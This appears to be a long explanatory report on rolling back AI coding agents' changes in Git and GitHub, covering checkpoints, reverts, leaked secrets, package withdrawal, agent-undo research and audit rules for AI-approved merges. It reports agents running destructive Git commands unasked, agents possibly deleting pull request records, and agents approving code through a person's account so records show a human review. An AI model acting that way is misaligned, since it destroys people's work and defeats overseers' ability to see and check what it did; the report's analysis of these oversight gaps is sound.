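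The developer now decides the fix was a mistake. The table shows what remains after each of three local rollbacks, assuming the developer starts on the agent's branch and hasn't pulled since the merge.

| Place | Restore the tool's checkpoint | `git reset --hard A` | Delete the local branch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working files | Old checkout page | Old checkout page | Old checkout page, after switching to main |
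| Local Git history | Branch still at C | Branch at A, C recoverable for a time | Branch gone, C recoverable for a time |
| Remote repository | Main at M, side branch at C | Main at M, side branch at C | Main at M, side branch at C |
| Pull request 42 | Merged | Merged | Merged |

The bottom two rows never change, except that the side branch may be missing from GitHub if the shop deletes branches after merging. The next time the developer pulls main, M and the tax fix come back. Git has no record that anyone rejected the fix. Before the pull, the laptop's main is one commit behind GitHub's, just as it would be if the developer had not yet pulled the merge.

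The developer may get no warning of this. After a hard reset, Git's status command reports a clean state, as the guide on beej.us notes. It may also report that main is up to date, because it compares main with the last position the laptop received from GitHub, which was from before the merge.

Restoring the checkpoint removes the fix from the laptop's files but not from the branch, so Git shows the removal as an uncommitted edit. If the agent then starts another task on that branch and commits every changed file, it will commit the removal along with the new work.

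### Reset and the reflog

According to Git's manual, the reset command moves the current branch to a chosen commit and can also change the files to match. With the "hard" option, it overwrites uncommitted edits, which Git provides no way to recover, as adamj.eu's *Git* (2024) explains. If the developer had spent the morning editing the shop's help pages in the same folder without committing, a hard reset would destroy that work and leave the agent's fix on GitHub. The post recommends the "keep" option instead, which preserves uncommitted edits and stops if any are in files it has to change.

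A hard reset also usually leaves untracked files in place, so a script the agent created but never added to Git would still be there.

C itself survives for a while. Git keeps a reflog, a list of the commits that each branch has pointed to, and a similar list for whatever the developer had checked out. Git's *Maintenance and Data Recovery* gives an example in which a repository has five commits and a hard reset moves its main branch back to the third. The last two disappear from the ordinary history, but the reflog still lists the identifier of the fifth, and creating a new branch at that identifier brings both back. If the reflog is gone too, Git's "fsck" command can search the database for commits that nothing points to.

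By default, Git's cleanup removes reflog entries after 30 days if their commits are no longer part of the branch, and after 90 days otherwise, according to Git's configuration manual. The 30-day limit would apply to C after a reset. Because the agent pushed C, the developer could also get it back from GitHub as long as the side branch exists there.

The reflog is useful when someone resets too far, but it also makes a reset a poor way to get rid of a secret. If the agent committed a password in C, the password is still on the laptop's disk after the reset. The reflog covers only the local repository, so if the agent was working on a temporary cloud machine, the reflog is lost when that machine is deleted.

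Coding tools can also get this wrong. In *Cursor IDE silently runs git stash + git reset HEAD*, a Cursor user, Razumovskiy, reported losing all his uncommitted changes while an agent was working. The reply on Cursor's forum called it an apparent bug in which the program ran destructive Git commands without asking. It said he could probably recover the changes, because `git stash` had saved them before the reset.

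### What coding tools' checkpoints save

Many coding tools have an undo function, separate from Git, that restores files to a saved checkpoint. Some tools record only the agent's edits, while others take a snapshot of the whole project folder.

Claude Code creates a checkpoint before each prompt and tracks the changes that Claude makes with its file-editing tools, according to Anthropic's documentation. It keeps snapshots for the 100 most recent checkpoints in a session and deletes them after about 30 days. If a developer gives the agent one instruction and leaves it to work for three hours, the only checkpoint is from before it started.

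Claude Code's checkpoints don't cover files that the agent changes by running shell commands. They usually don't cover edits by subagents (helper agents that the main agent starts), by the developer, or by another session running at the same time. A restore also skips files that are links to other files, and shows a warning when it does.

The gap for shell commands matters most here because agents usually run Git through the shell. In the example, the agent probably committed C, pushed it and merged pull request 42 this way. The checkpoint would then restore the checkout page on the laptop but undo none of those steps.

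Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent, offers both kinds of undo. According to Google's *Rewind*, its rewind command reverses changes made with the agent's edit tools but not manual edits or changes made through the shell tool. A separate restore command, described in Google's *Checkpointing*, uses snapshots of the whole project, which are off by default. When they are on, Gemini CLI takes a snapshot each time the user approves a tool that modifies files, before the tool runs. It stores the snapshot in the user's home folder, in a Git repository separate from the project's own. Restoring a snapshot returns every project file to its saved state, which presumably also reverses changes that shell commands made inside the project.

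Cursor saves the state of all modified files before its agent makes significant changes. It stores these checkpoints on the user's machine, separately from Git, and in its documentation it tells people to use them only to undo the agent's changes. The documentation doesn't specify whether checkpoints cover files the agent changed with terminal commands, so a developer who depends on that would need to test it first.

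Saving more can make a rollback riskier for the developer. An earlier design of GitHub's Copilot CLI restored the entire workspace, including the checked-out Git commit and branch. GitHub warned that this also reversed the developer's own edits, deleted any new files and could not be undone. The newer design restores only the files Copilot changed and skips any that someone has edited since. It also skips files larger than 10 MB, and saves nothing for a turn in which more than 500 files changed. GitHub's current page still includes the old warning, so it is inconsistent about what happens to changes made by shell commands.

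Snapshots of the whole folder have limits too. Docker's coding agent leaves out new files over 2 MiB and any files Git is set to ignore, according to Docker's *Snapshots*. Teams often set Git to ignore files that hold passwords and local settings, so a snapshot can't restore those files if the agent damages them. Docker's snapshots also cover only the folder where the agent is working. Checkpoints in Amazon's Kiro have the same limit and last only until the session ends, according to Kiro's documentation.

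An agent can also do things that restoring the project folder would not undo, such as installing a program, changing a database or sending a test email to real customers. Unlike the other tools here, Replit, which runs agents and hosts the apps they build, lets users choose to restore a connected database along with the code. That could undo a bad database change at the shop, but it would also remove any real orders recorded since the checkpoint, and it would not recall the emails.

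Cline takes a snapshot after each tool use, including shell commands, and also covers files that Git doesn't track. Its documentation makes a much bolder claim for these checkpoints, suggesting that users can let the agent move fast instead of carefully reviewing each change because "The cost of a mistake drops to nearly zero." That is plausible for a bad edit to a project file, but wrong for a mistake whose effects have spread beyond the machine. For example, when someone published an unauthorised version of Cline to npm, no developer could have withdrawn it by restoring a checkpoint.

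Several tools let the user remove recent messages as well as restore files, and Google says the model then loses all memory of the removed messages. If the developer rewinds the conversation to before the tax fix, it no longer shows that the agent pushed C or that pull request 42 exists. Asked to fix the rounding again, the agent could open a second pull request for a page that has already changed on GitHub's main branch. If the developer restores only the files, the agent may act as if its edits were still there. In either case, the developer should tell the agent what is now on the laptop and what is on GitHub.

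### Why GitHub doesn't change

Most Git commands use only the files and history on the local machine. Git's handbook gives the example of someone who commits work on a plane and uploads it after landing. The developer at the shop could carry out all three rollbacks without a connection, so none of them can change anything on GitHub.

GitHub changes a branch only when an account with permission instructs it to, for example by pushing commits or clicking the merge button. According to Git's manual, a push updates branches in the remote repository to match local ones. To undo M on the shared main branch, someone has to send GitHub a new instruction, such as a revert, which is also subject to the shop's branch protection.

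This separation is inconvenient for the developer who wants the tax fix gone, but it protects everyone else. If a reset on one laptop changed the remote repository, any developer cleaning up their own copy could erase their colleagues' work.

A rollback doesn't take away the agent's permissions either. If the agent had permission to push, it can still push after the reset, so a developer who wants to stop a misbehaving agent has to end its session or revoke its credentials before cleaning up the files.

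### The push as a gate

Before the push, a local rollback undoes the code change almost completely. C exists on one machine, so no colleague has built on it, no workflow on GitHub has run it and there is no pull request to close. For that reason, the guide on beej.us tells readers to use a hard reset only on commits they haven't pushed. The reflog keeps a copy of C for a while, and otherwise the main things left are the side effects of commands the agent ran.

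After the push, other people and programs may already have the code, and control of one laptop is no longer enough to undo the change. The push is therefore a natural place to require approval. Approval at that point also lets the reviewer read the whole difference between A and C, which a permission prompt does not.

A gate that watches only for the push command would miss other ways to change the code on GitHub. The agent can merge pull request 42 by sending a request to GitHub, and a program with write access can also edit files there directly. It's safer to withhold credentials with write access from the agent until a person approves, because all of these routes need them.

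Approving each push is less practical for agents that work in the cloud, because their files are on a remote machine and the developer may first see the work when it reaches GitHub. Cursor doesn't show its restore button in cloud sessions, and a reply in the forum thread *Restore Checkpoint not an option* says this is by design. A team using such an agent could let it push freely to a side branch, much as GitHub does with Copilot cloud agent, and require a person's approval before the merge. That approval would come too late to stop a password from leaking when the agent pushes it.

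## What can be undone after a push, a pull request or a merge?

Once an agent's work has left its machine, people can usually correct the code on GitHub, but they can't take back what others have already copied, read or acted on. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for restoring an earlier state exactly: someone has a full record of it, they have permission to restore it, and no outsider has seen the change or acted on it. Git nearly always meets the first condition for code, but the other two get harder to meet as a change moves from push to release.

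In the online shop's repository, main started at commit A. The agent pushed its tax fix to a side branch as commit C. Squash-merging pull request 42 then put the same fix on main as commit M. The table covers these steps and three more that could follow.

| What happened | Remedy | Who can do it | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent pushed C | Delete the side branch or force-push over it | Anyone with write access, if branch rules allow it | C in other people's copies and on GitHub |
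| Agent opened pull request 42 | Close or archive it | The author or a colleague with write access can close it; only administrators can archive it | Emails already sent, effects of test runs, and usually the full record |
| Someone merged it as M | Revert M | Anyone who can get a change through main's branch protection | M in the history, and later work that depends on it |
| The shop released M | Redeploy the old version | Anyone with permission to deploy | M on main, changed data, wrong charges |
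| Someone published a package | Withdraw it or warn users | The package's owners, within the registry's rules | Copies that people have installed |
| The program emailed customers | Send a correction | Anyone who can email them | The first email |

### After the push

The developer can either delete the side branch or force-push to move it back to A on GitHub. To delete it, the developer has to close pull request 42 first, because according to GitHub's *Deleting and restoring branches in a pull request*, users can't delete a branch while an open pull request uses it.

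Neither one gets rid of C. GitHub's *Removing sensitive data from a repository* warns that after a force-push, commits may still be accessible in clones and forks (copies of the repository under other accounts), through pull requests that refer to them, and in cached pages that anyone with access can open using the commit's identifier. GitGuardian's *Demystifying GitHub Cached Views* explains that GitHub stores a repository and its forks together as one network, so a commit deleted from one stays visible through the others.

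*How bad can it git?* (2019) summarises a study that recovered the full contents of deleted commits from GitHub even after their owners had rewritten the history. Recovering a deleted commit requires its identifier, and Brizinov, in *How I Scanned all of GitHub’s “Oops Commits” for Leaked Secrets*, describes an easy way to find it. A public archive records activity in GitHub's public repositories. A push event that contains no commits usually means somebody moved a branch backwards, and the event includes the identifier of the commit they were trying to remove.

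Brizinov scanned all such events since 2020 and found thousands of passwords and keys that still worked. One gave him administrator access to every repository of Istio, a widely used networking project. The Istio team revoked that access soon after he reported the leak. Truffle Security, which worked with him, makes tools for finding leaked secrets, so it benefits if the problem looks large. But anyone can check the method, and Leon counts tens of millions of these leftover commits in *How to Scan Force Pushed Commits for Secrets*.

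The archive doesn't cover private repositories. If the shop's repository is private, C is exposed only to people and programs with access to it. That is a much smaller problem, though those programs may include other companies' agents.

If C contains the key to the shop's payment provider, the developer should therefore revoke the key before rewriting the history. GitHub also advises this and says that revoking the key may be enough, because a revoked key is useless to anyone who finds it. The shop should also check the provider's logs, since revoking the key doesn't reverse anything a thief has already done with it.

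Many people clean up the history after leaking a key but leave the key working. Truffle Security's *Leaked and Still Live* examined more than 22,000 working secrets on GitLab and Bitbucket. Where developers had tried to fix the leak, the vast majority had overwritten the file, deleted the repository or rewritten the history, none of which disables a key. Because the study included only working secrets, it left out those that developers had revoked and can't show how most people respond to a leak.

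Some data has no replacement. If the agent committed a file of customers' home addresses, the shop can't issue the customers new ones, and rewriting the history may be worth the trouble. GitHub describes a long procedure:

1. The developer removes the file from every commit in a fresh copy of the repository, using a tool called git-filter-repo.
2. An administrator turns off any branch protection that blocks force-pushes, and the developer overwrites the repository on GitHub.
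3. The developer asks GitHub's support staff to deal with the pull requests, because GitHub keeps its own read-only pointers to their commits. The staff delete the affected pull requests or detach them from the data, remove the cached pages and clear the data from storage. They do this only for sensitive data, and only if replacing credentials wouldn't solve the problem.
4. Everyone else with an old copy deletes it or cleans it up, and the owners of any forks do the same.

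The fourth step is the easiest to get wrong. A colleague with an old clone, or an agent that has kept an old working folder, can put the addresses back on GitHub with an ordinary pull and push. The rewrite also gives every commit after the leak a new identifier, which breaks any tool that relied on the old ones. It can also help someone with an old clone find the data, since they can compare the clone with the new history and see what is missing.

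### After the pull request

Closing pull request 42 before anyone merges it keeps the fix out of main, so it takes less work than the other remedies. The discussion, the diff and the test results stay on the page. GitHub has already emailed people who follow the repository, and any tests that ran may already have had effects elsewhere, such as creating test orders with the payment provider. If the repository is public, strangers may have used the contents, as they did after OpenAI's model posted its contest method.

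Since July 2026, a repository's administrators have also been able to hide a pull request by archiving it, which closes and locks it (GitHub, *Repository admins can archive pull requests*, 2026). Anyone who isn't an administrator then gets a "not found" error at its address. Administrators can still see everything in it and can make it visible again.

Permanently deleting a pull request is harder. GitHub's *Archive pull requests* mentions deletion as a more drastic step but doesn't explain who can do it. A reply in an old forum thread, kazitek's *Delete an unmerged pull request*, says that users can't delete pull requests through the website and that support staff delete them only if they contain sensitive information. That fits the current procedure for leaked data, so the shop should probably assume it can't delete pull request 42 itself.

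Whether a pull request can be deleted depends partly on the platform. On Bitbucket Data Center, which companies run on their own servers, authors can delete their own pull requests by default, and repository administrators can delete anyone's, according to Atlassian's *How to turn off the ability to delete pull requests in Bitbucket*. An agent that opened a pull request there might be able to erase the record of it. A team that wants to know what its agents proposed should turn deletion off.

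### After the merge

The usual remedy for M is a revert, a new commit that cancels M's changes but leaves M in the history. If nothing else has merged, main's files then match those at A. Colleagues receive the revert the next time they pull, so the fix doesn't come straight back as it did after local rollbacks. A revert doesn't help with a leaked key, because anyone can still read M in the history.

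If other changes have merged since M, Git tries to remove only what M added. Waghmare and Sufi's tests on small text files illustrate why this is better than restoring an old copy. In their eight cases where somebody had edited a file after the agent, restoring the old version erased the later edit every time. A three-way merge, the method Git uses for reverts, removed the agent's edit and kept the later one in all four cases where the two were in separate paragraphs. In the other four, where both edits were on the same line, the merge left the decision to a person.

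A revert can also apply without a conflict and still break something. Suppose the agent's fix added a rounding function, and the next day another agent used that function on the invoice page. Reverting M deletes the function. Git reports no conflict because nobody has since edited the lines that M changed, but the invoice page stops working. The shop will find out before merging the revert only if its tests cover that page.

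Whoever does this should also identify the bad commit by name rather than by position. In another of Waghmare and Sufi's tests, a colleague committed after the agent did, and a command to undo the last commit removed the colleague's work from the branch and left the agent's.

Reverting an ordinary merge takes more care. If the shop had used one instead of a squash merge, M would have two parents, the previous tip of main and the tip of the side branch, and the developer would have to specify main as the one to keep. The revert would undo C's changes but leave C in main's history, and Git's manual warns that later merges won't bring such changes back. If the agent corrected its fix in a new commit, D, and merged the side branch again, main would get D's changes without C's, which is only half the fix. The developer would have to revert the revert before merging again. The shop's squash merge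 avoids this problem because C itself never became part of main's history.

On a protected branch, a revert has to meet the same conditions as the original change. GitHub's revert button opens a new pull request, and at the shop a colleague has to approve it. If the checkout page breaks at two in the morning and the only developer awake wrote the revert, the fix has to wait for a colleague unless an administrator bypasses the rule. A real advantage of letting agents merge without review is that the team can merge reverts faster too. The revert still needs checking, as the invoice page example shows.

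A force-push could remove M from main's history, but it would also remove everything merged after M, and every colleague's copy would no longer match GitHub's. Teams commonly block force-pushes to main for this reason.

### After the release

A deployment rollback restores the previous version of the product. It doesn't change main, so it needn't wait for a code review, and it's often the quickest way to stop the damage. But M stays on main, so somebody has to revert it before the next release.

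The rollback also leaves the data unchanged, so customers who paid the wrong tax have still paid it. The shop can refund them, but that compensates for the mistake without undoing it. Bank statements will still show the charge and the refund, and some customers will have complained or switched to another shop.

Changes that destroy data are harder to undo. Suppose the tax fix came with a database change that deleted the column of tax amounts already charged, because the new code calculates them when needed. The old version of the program expects that column, so redeploying it could break the whole checkout page. A revert restores the code that created the column but not its contents. Restoring last night's backup would recover the contents but lose today's orders, the same trade-off as with Replit's database restore.

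Someone therefore has to prepare the undo before the change runs. *CoAgent* (2026), a design for several agents working on the same system, requires every tool to have three parts: one that saves whatever an undo would need, one that makes the change, and one that reverses it. For a command that deletes a database, the first part saves a copy of the database's structure and contents, because the database can't be reconstructed without it.

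Anyone restoring a saved copy still has to account for changes made since. In Waghmare and Sufi's database tests, deleting a table that the agent had created also deleted a row somebody had since added. The database looked the same as it had before the agent acted, so a test that compared only those two states would have passed. When they restored an old value only if nobody had changed it since, the newer data survived.

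### Published packages and messages

If the shop also published its rounding code as a package for other shops, the registry's rules would limit when it could withdraw a bad version. On npm, a package's owner can withdraw it within 72 hours of publication if no other package depends on it. After that, the owner can withdraw it only if it has no dependents, fewer than 300 downloads in the past week and a single owner. A widely used package therefore usually has to stay, but its owner can deprecate it, which shows a warning to everyone who downloads it.

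Nobody can restore a version withdrawn from npm or reuse its number. The shop would have to publish the corrected code under a new number. If it withdrew every version of the package, it would also have to wait 24 hours before publishing another.

PyPI, the main registry for Python packages, is more permissive. Woodruff and Challande (2024), in *Limiting deletions on PyPI*, described deletion there as completely unrestricted and proposed a 72-hour limit. They withdrew the proposal in September 2025, after discussion suggested it was the wrong process for changing PyPI's policies. PyPI doesn't appear to have restricted deletion since.

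Deleting a package can do more harm than leaving it up. In 2022 the maintainer of the small package atomicwrites deleted it without realising that all its old releases would go too, which broke other projects, including the popular testing tool pytest. Deletion also frees the project's name. The forum thread *Delete an existing project on pypi and then create one* quotes PyPI's warning that any other user can then publish under that name, as long as they don't reuse the old file names. An attacker could take over the name of a package that people still install.

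The milder remedy is to yank a release. Installers then ignore it unless a user has asked for exactly that version (PyPI's *Yanking*). Other people's software keeps working, but anyone who has pinned their project to the bad version will still get it. The shop also can't add a corrected file to a release more than 14 days old. PyPI has rejected such files since July 2026, so that an attacker with a stolen token can't add malware to a version people already trust (PyPI's *Releases now reject new files after 14 days* (2026)).

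None of these steps removes the package from a computer that has already installed it. Sending an email can't be fully undone either. If the tax fix sent customers wrong invoices, the shop can send correct ones and apologise, but some customers will have passed the first invoice to their accountant.

### How much time there is

Whether a defect reaches customers at all depends on timing. Let *d* be the time from the merge until someone or something detects the defect, *s* the time it takes to stop the release, and *r* the time from merge to production. The defect stays out of production only if

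d + s < r

If a change takes 12 minutes to reach production and stopping a release takes two, the team has less than ten minutes to detect a problem. A person is unlikely to detect it in that time, but an automated test that runs after the merge might, and could prevent the problem from reaching production if it can stop the release on its own. A team that moves tests from before the merge to after it is relying on them to finish within that time, unless the release waits for them.

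Making *r* longer also works. Dependabot does this for outside packages with a waiting period, which is three days by default, according to Slashdot's *New GitHub, PyPI Policies Hope to Boost Supply Chain Security*. Security fixes skip it. A team could also delay its own releases, but this would delay its repairs too unless it exempted them.

If the team misses the deadline, the damage grows every hour. Suppose the shop takes 50 orders an hour, notices the wrong tax 24 hours after the merge and needs another half hour to roll back. The bad version reached production 12 minutes after the merge, so it was live for 24.3 hours, and the shop has about 1,215 orders to check.

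Meanwhile, other changes merge on top of the bad one. At 400 merges a week, roughly the number of pull requests in Vercel's repository, about 57 arrive in 24 hours. Most will have nothing to do with tax. But if each independently had a 2% chance of touching or using the same code, the chance that at least one did would be about 5% after one hour and about 68% after 24 hours (1 − 0.98⁵⁷). The 2% is only an assumption, but at any similar rate a revert is much more likely to be simple on the first day than on the fifth. At the rate of Anthropic's monorepo, 1,250 changes would arrive in the first hour.

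### Research on undo for agents

In 2024, Patil and colleagues proposed GoEX, an early attempt to build undo into the systems that run agents. They argued that people often find it easier to judge an action after seeing its result than to approve it in advance, so the system should offer an undo where one exists and limit the possible damage where it doesn't. Undo is still uncommon. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found that only 27 of the 435 works it examined had any rollback mechanism.

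Several designs use the saga, a database technique from 1987. A saga divides a long task into smaller steps and gives each one a compensating action, as *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) explains. If a later step fails, the system runs the compensating actions. SagaLLM, from 2025, has a language model write these actions when it plans the work, according to *POLAR* (2026). Sagas work for a hotel booking, which the agent can cancel for a fee, but they can't help when no compensating action exists, such as after revealing a password.

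Newer systems handle such actions by delaying them. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that books a flight, a hotel and a car, then emails the customer. The system makes the bookings at once and cancels them if something goes wrong. It holds the email until the whole task is ready to finish, and notifies the agent that it is queued. In a test, the system sent all 500 emails that should have gone out and none of the 500 that shouldn't have.

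Atomix stood out less at recovering from failures. When the researchers made 30% of tool calls fail, it completed 17 of 30 tasks cleanly. Most of the alternatives completed almost none, but a simpler method based on replaying checkpoints completed 16. Atomix's main advantage over that method is that it holds back actions it can't undo.

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that goes further and checks the whole task before releasing anything. The system makes local edits in a temporary copy and holds outgoing actions in an outbox. It also tracks where each piece of information came from, so it can detect when a harmless-looking Slack message summarises a log containing a key. In 45 risky test tasks, Cordon stopped every forbidden action before it took effect, while adapted versions of existing defences stopped 14. The researchers chose the tasks themselves, so the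 perfect score may not carry over to other work. Once Cordon releases an action, it can only keep records to help people compensate for it.

*L3M* (2026), another system for running agents, can undo an agent's local Git commits but lists the undo for a push as "none". It instead restricts which repositories the agent may push to. *AgentRewind* (2026) cannot undo anything outside the agent's working folder. If that folder is a Git repository, even the agent's local commits remain after a rewind.

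All of this depends on somebody labelling each action correctly. If a developer labels sending an email as reversible, Atomix will send the email immediately. People can also disagree about the labels. Waghmare and Sufi drew up a draft list that sorts 536 agent tools into five classes, from no effect to irreversible. When Sufi reviewed a sample with AI help, he agreed with the draft on only 75 of 148 tools and rated 67 of the others as harder to undo. The two sets of ratings can't both be right, but a review by one co-author can't settle which labels are correct.

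Unlike holding back an email, holding back a push also means the agent has to finish the task without GitHub's test results, though the shop could run the same tests in a sandbox before the push. If the shop holds back only the merge, the agent can still push. GitHub's push protection can block a push that contains a key it recognises, but it might not detect a file of home addresses.

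## Do auditors accept a merge that no person reviewed?

Some auditors apparently do. Vercel says it stayed compliant with SOC 2, a common security audit, after it let an AI agent approve code changes. Intercom says it worked with its auditors to confirm that its own system meets the requirements. Both claims come from the companies rather than their auditors. SOC 2's criteria don't require a second person to review each change, but some other standards do. An auditor might also accept an unreviewed merge without realising it, because an agent that approves a change through a developer's account leaves the same record on GitHub as the developer would.

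### Separation of duties

Separation of duties means dividing a job so that nobody can complete it alone. For example, an employee who requests a payment shouldn't also approve it. A dishonest employee then needs an accomplice, and a second person might notice an honest mistake.

In *Deployment Approvals*, the software company Stacc, for example, bars developers from deploying their own changes without approval from someone who understands what is changing and accepts the risk. An AI reviewer may well understand the change, but it has no authority to accept a risk for the company. A person has to accept that risk in advance by agreeing to the policy that the AI applies.

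Agents also make it harder to count the parties. If one developer at the online shop directs both the agent that writes the tax fix and the agent that approves it, that developer controls both steps. If another team runs the reviewing agent and the developer can't change its instructions, there is some separation, even though no second person reads the fix.

### What SOC 2 requires

SOC 2 is a report by an independent accounting firm on how a company protects the systems and data it handles for its customers. A Type 1 report covers only whether the company has designed suitable controls. A Type 2 report also covers whether the controls worked over a period, and describes the auditor's tests and their results. METR's *2025 SOC 2 Type 1 Report* (2025), for example, covers the design of controls at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, as of 1 August 2025. A Type 1 report can't show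 whether people followed the controls afterwards. Vercel and Intercom don't say in their posts which type they have.

The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) writes the criteria that SOC 2 auditors apply. Criterion CC8.1, in AICPA's *2017 Trust Services Criteria for Security, Availability, Processing Integrity, Confidentiality, and Privacy* (2020), requires a company, among other things, to authorise, document, test and approve its software changes. The criterion doesn't mention code review or set a number of approvers. Colby (2023) points out in *Trust Services Criteria (TSCs) for SOC 2 Reports* that the AICPA document doesn't define the controls. Each company chooses its own, and the auditor judges whether they meet the criterion.

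Under each criterion, AICPA lists "points of focus", which are characteristics that a company and its auditor may want to consider. Those for CC8.1 include a process for approving changes before they are implemented and another for emergency changes. Under a different criterion, CC5.1, one point is that management should separate incompatible duties and, where that isn't practical, develop alternative controls. This leaves some room for a developer like Mikhalev, who has no second person to review his work. AICPA also states that using the criteria doesn't require assessing whether each point is addressed.

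The AICPA revised the points of focus in 2022, and accounting firms describe the revision differently. EY's *AICPA revises guidance on applying its Trust Services Criteria* (2022) says that the criteria themselves didn't change and that a company still doesn't have to meet every point. Baker Tilly's *SOC 2 trust services criteria points of focus* mentions clearer guidance on separation of duties in change management. Wolf & Company's *Key Updates to Trust Services Criteria for SOC 2 Reports*, however, calls the revised points new requirements, including one that nobody should be able to approve or test their own work.

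None of these firms was writing about AI agents, but a company whose auditor thinks like Wolf & Company should probably expect more questions about automatic approval than one whose auditor thinks like EY. For instance, it's unclear whether Claude is approving its own work when one Claude agent approves code that another wrote.

Teams commonly offer a colleague's approval on the pull request as evidence for CC8.1, which is convenient because GitHub records it automatically. But it's only one option. A SOC 2 guide from Sensiba lists peer code review as one kind of testing, alongside unit tests, regression tests and user trials.

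But a company that has promised peer review may have to provide it. In a SOC 2 audit, the company's objectives include its commitments to customers, which AICPA says can be made in contracts and in public statements such as privacy notices. If the shop's website promises that a second developer reviews every change, an unreviewed merge breaks that promise, even though CC8.1 doesn't require that review. The shop should update the promise before it changes its branch rules to allow unreviewed merges.

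The point of focus on approval also places approval before implementation, which need not mean before the merge. A team could let agents merge freely and have a person approve each release. That might satisfy an auditor, but someone who approves a nightly release containing forty changes is unlikely to have read them all.

### Standards that do ask for a second person

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a framework that software producers can use to show how they protect their code. Its *Source* requirements have four levels. At Level 3, the hosting platform must enforce the technical rules that the organisation has chosen for its protected branches. A team that requires tests to pass but doesn't require human review could reach that level.

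Level 4, by contrast, requires two trusted persons to agree to every change before it enters a protected branch. SLSA defines a trusted person as a human whom the organisation has authorised to propose and approve changes. The two can be the uploader and a reviewer, or two reviewers, and their approval has to cover the final revision.

Read literally, this means the shop needs two human reviewers if an agent uploads the tax fix under its own account, since the agent doesn't count as a person, but only one if a developer uploads the same code. Giving agents separate accounts makes a team's records more accurate, but it could therefore require an extra approval at Level 4.

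As an exception, an organisation may let a "trusted robot", such as Dependabot or a bot that moves code between repositories, merge changes that two people haven't reviewed. But no one person can be able to influence the robot's identity or code. It would be hard to argue that a coding agent meets this condition if it does whatever a developer types, and harder still if strangers can instruct it, as they could with Cline's issue-sorting agent.

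SLSA also counts a rule as continuously enforced only while it stays on. If a team turns off required review for one merge to main, it has to restart its record of continuous enforcement from a later revision.

SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), also covers change control. According to Kosli's *Deployment Approvals*, control CM-3 requires formal approval before a change goes to production, and AC-5 requires the approver to be someone other than the person who made the change. This summary may be stricter than the official text, because Kosli sells software for recording such approvals and NIST leaves many details to each organisation. Even on Kosli's reading, a change needs approval before deployment, not before the merge.

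The online shop takes card payments, so it would also need to check PCI DSS, the card industry's security standard, which has its own rules on code review.

### What Vercel and Intercom say

Vercel argues that compliance frameworks require a well-defined change management programme but don't specifically require manual peer review. This fairly describes CC8.1, but not SLSA's Level 4. Vercel's head of governance, risk and compliance, Kacee Taylor, helped design the risk framework from the beginning and tracked its performance.

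Vercel also says the classifier improved its records, because every pull request now has a written risk assessment, while many used to have only an approval with no comment. The company checks its revert rate, rollbacks and classifier accuracy every week, which gives it some evidence about whether the process works.

This is a good argument against relying on silent approvals. But a language model can write a fluent justification for a wrong label, so an auditor shouldn't treat a longer record as proof of a better decision. The weekly measurements are more persuasive. Vercel doesn't name its auditor or describe any discussion with one.

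Intercom says it approached its auditors, Schellman, before expanding automatic approval, and worked with them to confirm that the process and its evidence meet the company's compliance frameworks. These include SOC 2, ISO 27001 (information security), ISO 42001 (AI management) and HIPAA, the American law on health data. The wording implies that Schellman agreed, but this is Intercom's own account, and Intercom doesn't say what Schellman examined or concluded.

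Intercom labels every pull request that its AI approves and logs it with the review comments, the test results and the merge. It argues that an auditor gets the same evidence as for a human approval, except for who approved the change. But separation of duties is a rule about who approves. Intercom's label is valuable because it lets an auditor see which approvals came from an AI and ask about them, and Bashi AI had no such label.

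### Agents behind a person's account

Bashi AI is a London startup whose software helps credit funds assess borrowers. Its prospective clients wanted to know how it protects their confidential documents, so the company began preparing for a SOC 2 audit. It chose non-author approval on GitHub as its evidence for CC8.1. Its rule allowed code into main or production only through a pull request that had passed its required check and that someone other than the author had approved.

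*Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) examines how well that evidence held up. Manji, the company's technical lead, works with two engineers and ran many Claude Code sessions at once. One session coordinated the work and ran the merges, while another reviewed the engineers' pull requests and submitted approvals. The agents had no GitHub accounts of their own and all used his, which could also change the branch protection.

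The study covers all 786 pull requests merged between 21 July and 16 October 2026. Agents seem to have been involved in 657 of them. Of these, 229 carried an explicit agent marker, and the other 428 came from Manji's account without one. To check that second group, he searched his saved session transcripts, which went back to mid-September, for the commands that opened the pull requests. An agent session had opened 330 of the 342 he could check.

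GitHub should have blocked any merge that broke the rule, but only where the rule was switched on. Manji therefore wrote a test that ignores the settings and works from the records of each merge. A merge passes if it meets two conditions:

1. Before the merge, an account other than the author's approved the head commit. This must be that reviewer's latest review, and it must still stand.
2. The required check ran on the same head commit and succeeded before the merge. If there were several runs, the last one to start before the merge counts.

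The shop's tax fix would fail the first condition if the agent pushed another commit after the approval. It would fail the second if the tests were still running at the time of the merge, even if they passed a minute later.

The test needs only permission to read GitHub's records. It took about a thousand requests for the 786 pull requests, so a team could run it regularly. These are the results, leaving out 63 merges of Dependabot-style updates:

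| Period and destination | Merges | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Setup, to 27 September | 391 | 103 |
| Transition, 28 September to 2 October | 59 | 41 |
| Enforced, from 3 October, into main | 263 | 263 |
| Enforced, into other branches | 10 | 4 |

During setup, administrators could merge without approval, and usually did. Automated tests were rarely the problem, since 379 of the 391 merges had a passing check. From 3 October the approval rule applied to everyone, including administrators, and every merge into main passed.

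### What the 71 approvals can show

That perfect score is weaker evidence of human review than it seems. For 192 of the 263 merges, a valid approval came from one of the engineers' accounts. For the other 71 (27%), the only valid approval came from Manji's account, and the transcripts show that an agent session submitted all 71 of those approvals.

In 57 of the 71 cases, the engineer's change also carried agent markers. One agent had built the change and another had submitted the approval, but GitHub showed one person approving another person's work.

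Manji searched the transcripts for approval and merge commands and matched them to events on GitHub. He checked 30 random matches by hand and found one error, in a merge that a later agent command had carried out. Most of the approval commands ran a script that approved a pull request only if every check on its head commit had passed. The script enforced the rule's testing requirement well, but it couldn't detect whether a person had looked at the code.

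For some of the 71 approvals, Manji had decided to accept the change and a session passed his decision on. For others, he left the decision to sessions that he had told to review the code critically. He kept no record of which approvals were which, and GitHub's records are identical in both cases. A person may have decided most of the 71 or very few, and it's too late to find out. This is a problem for an audit because the company can't show that its control worked, even where it did.

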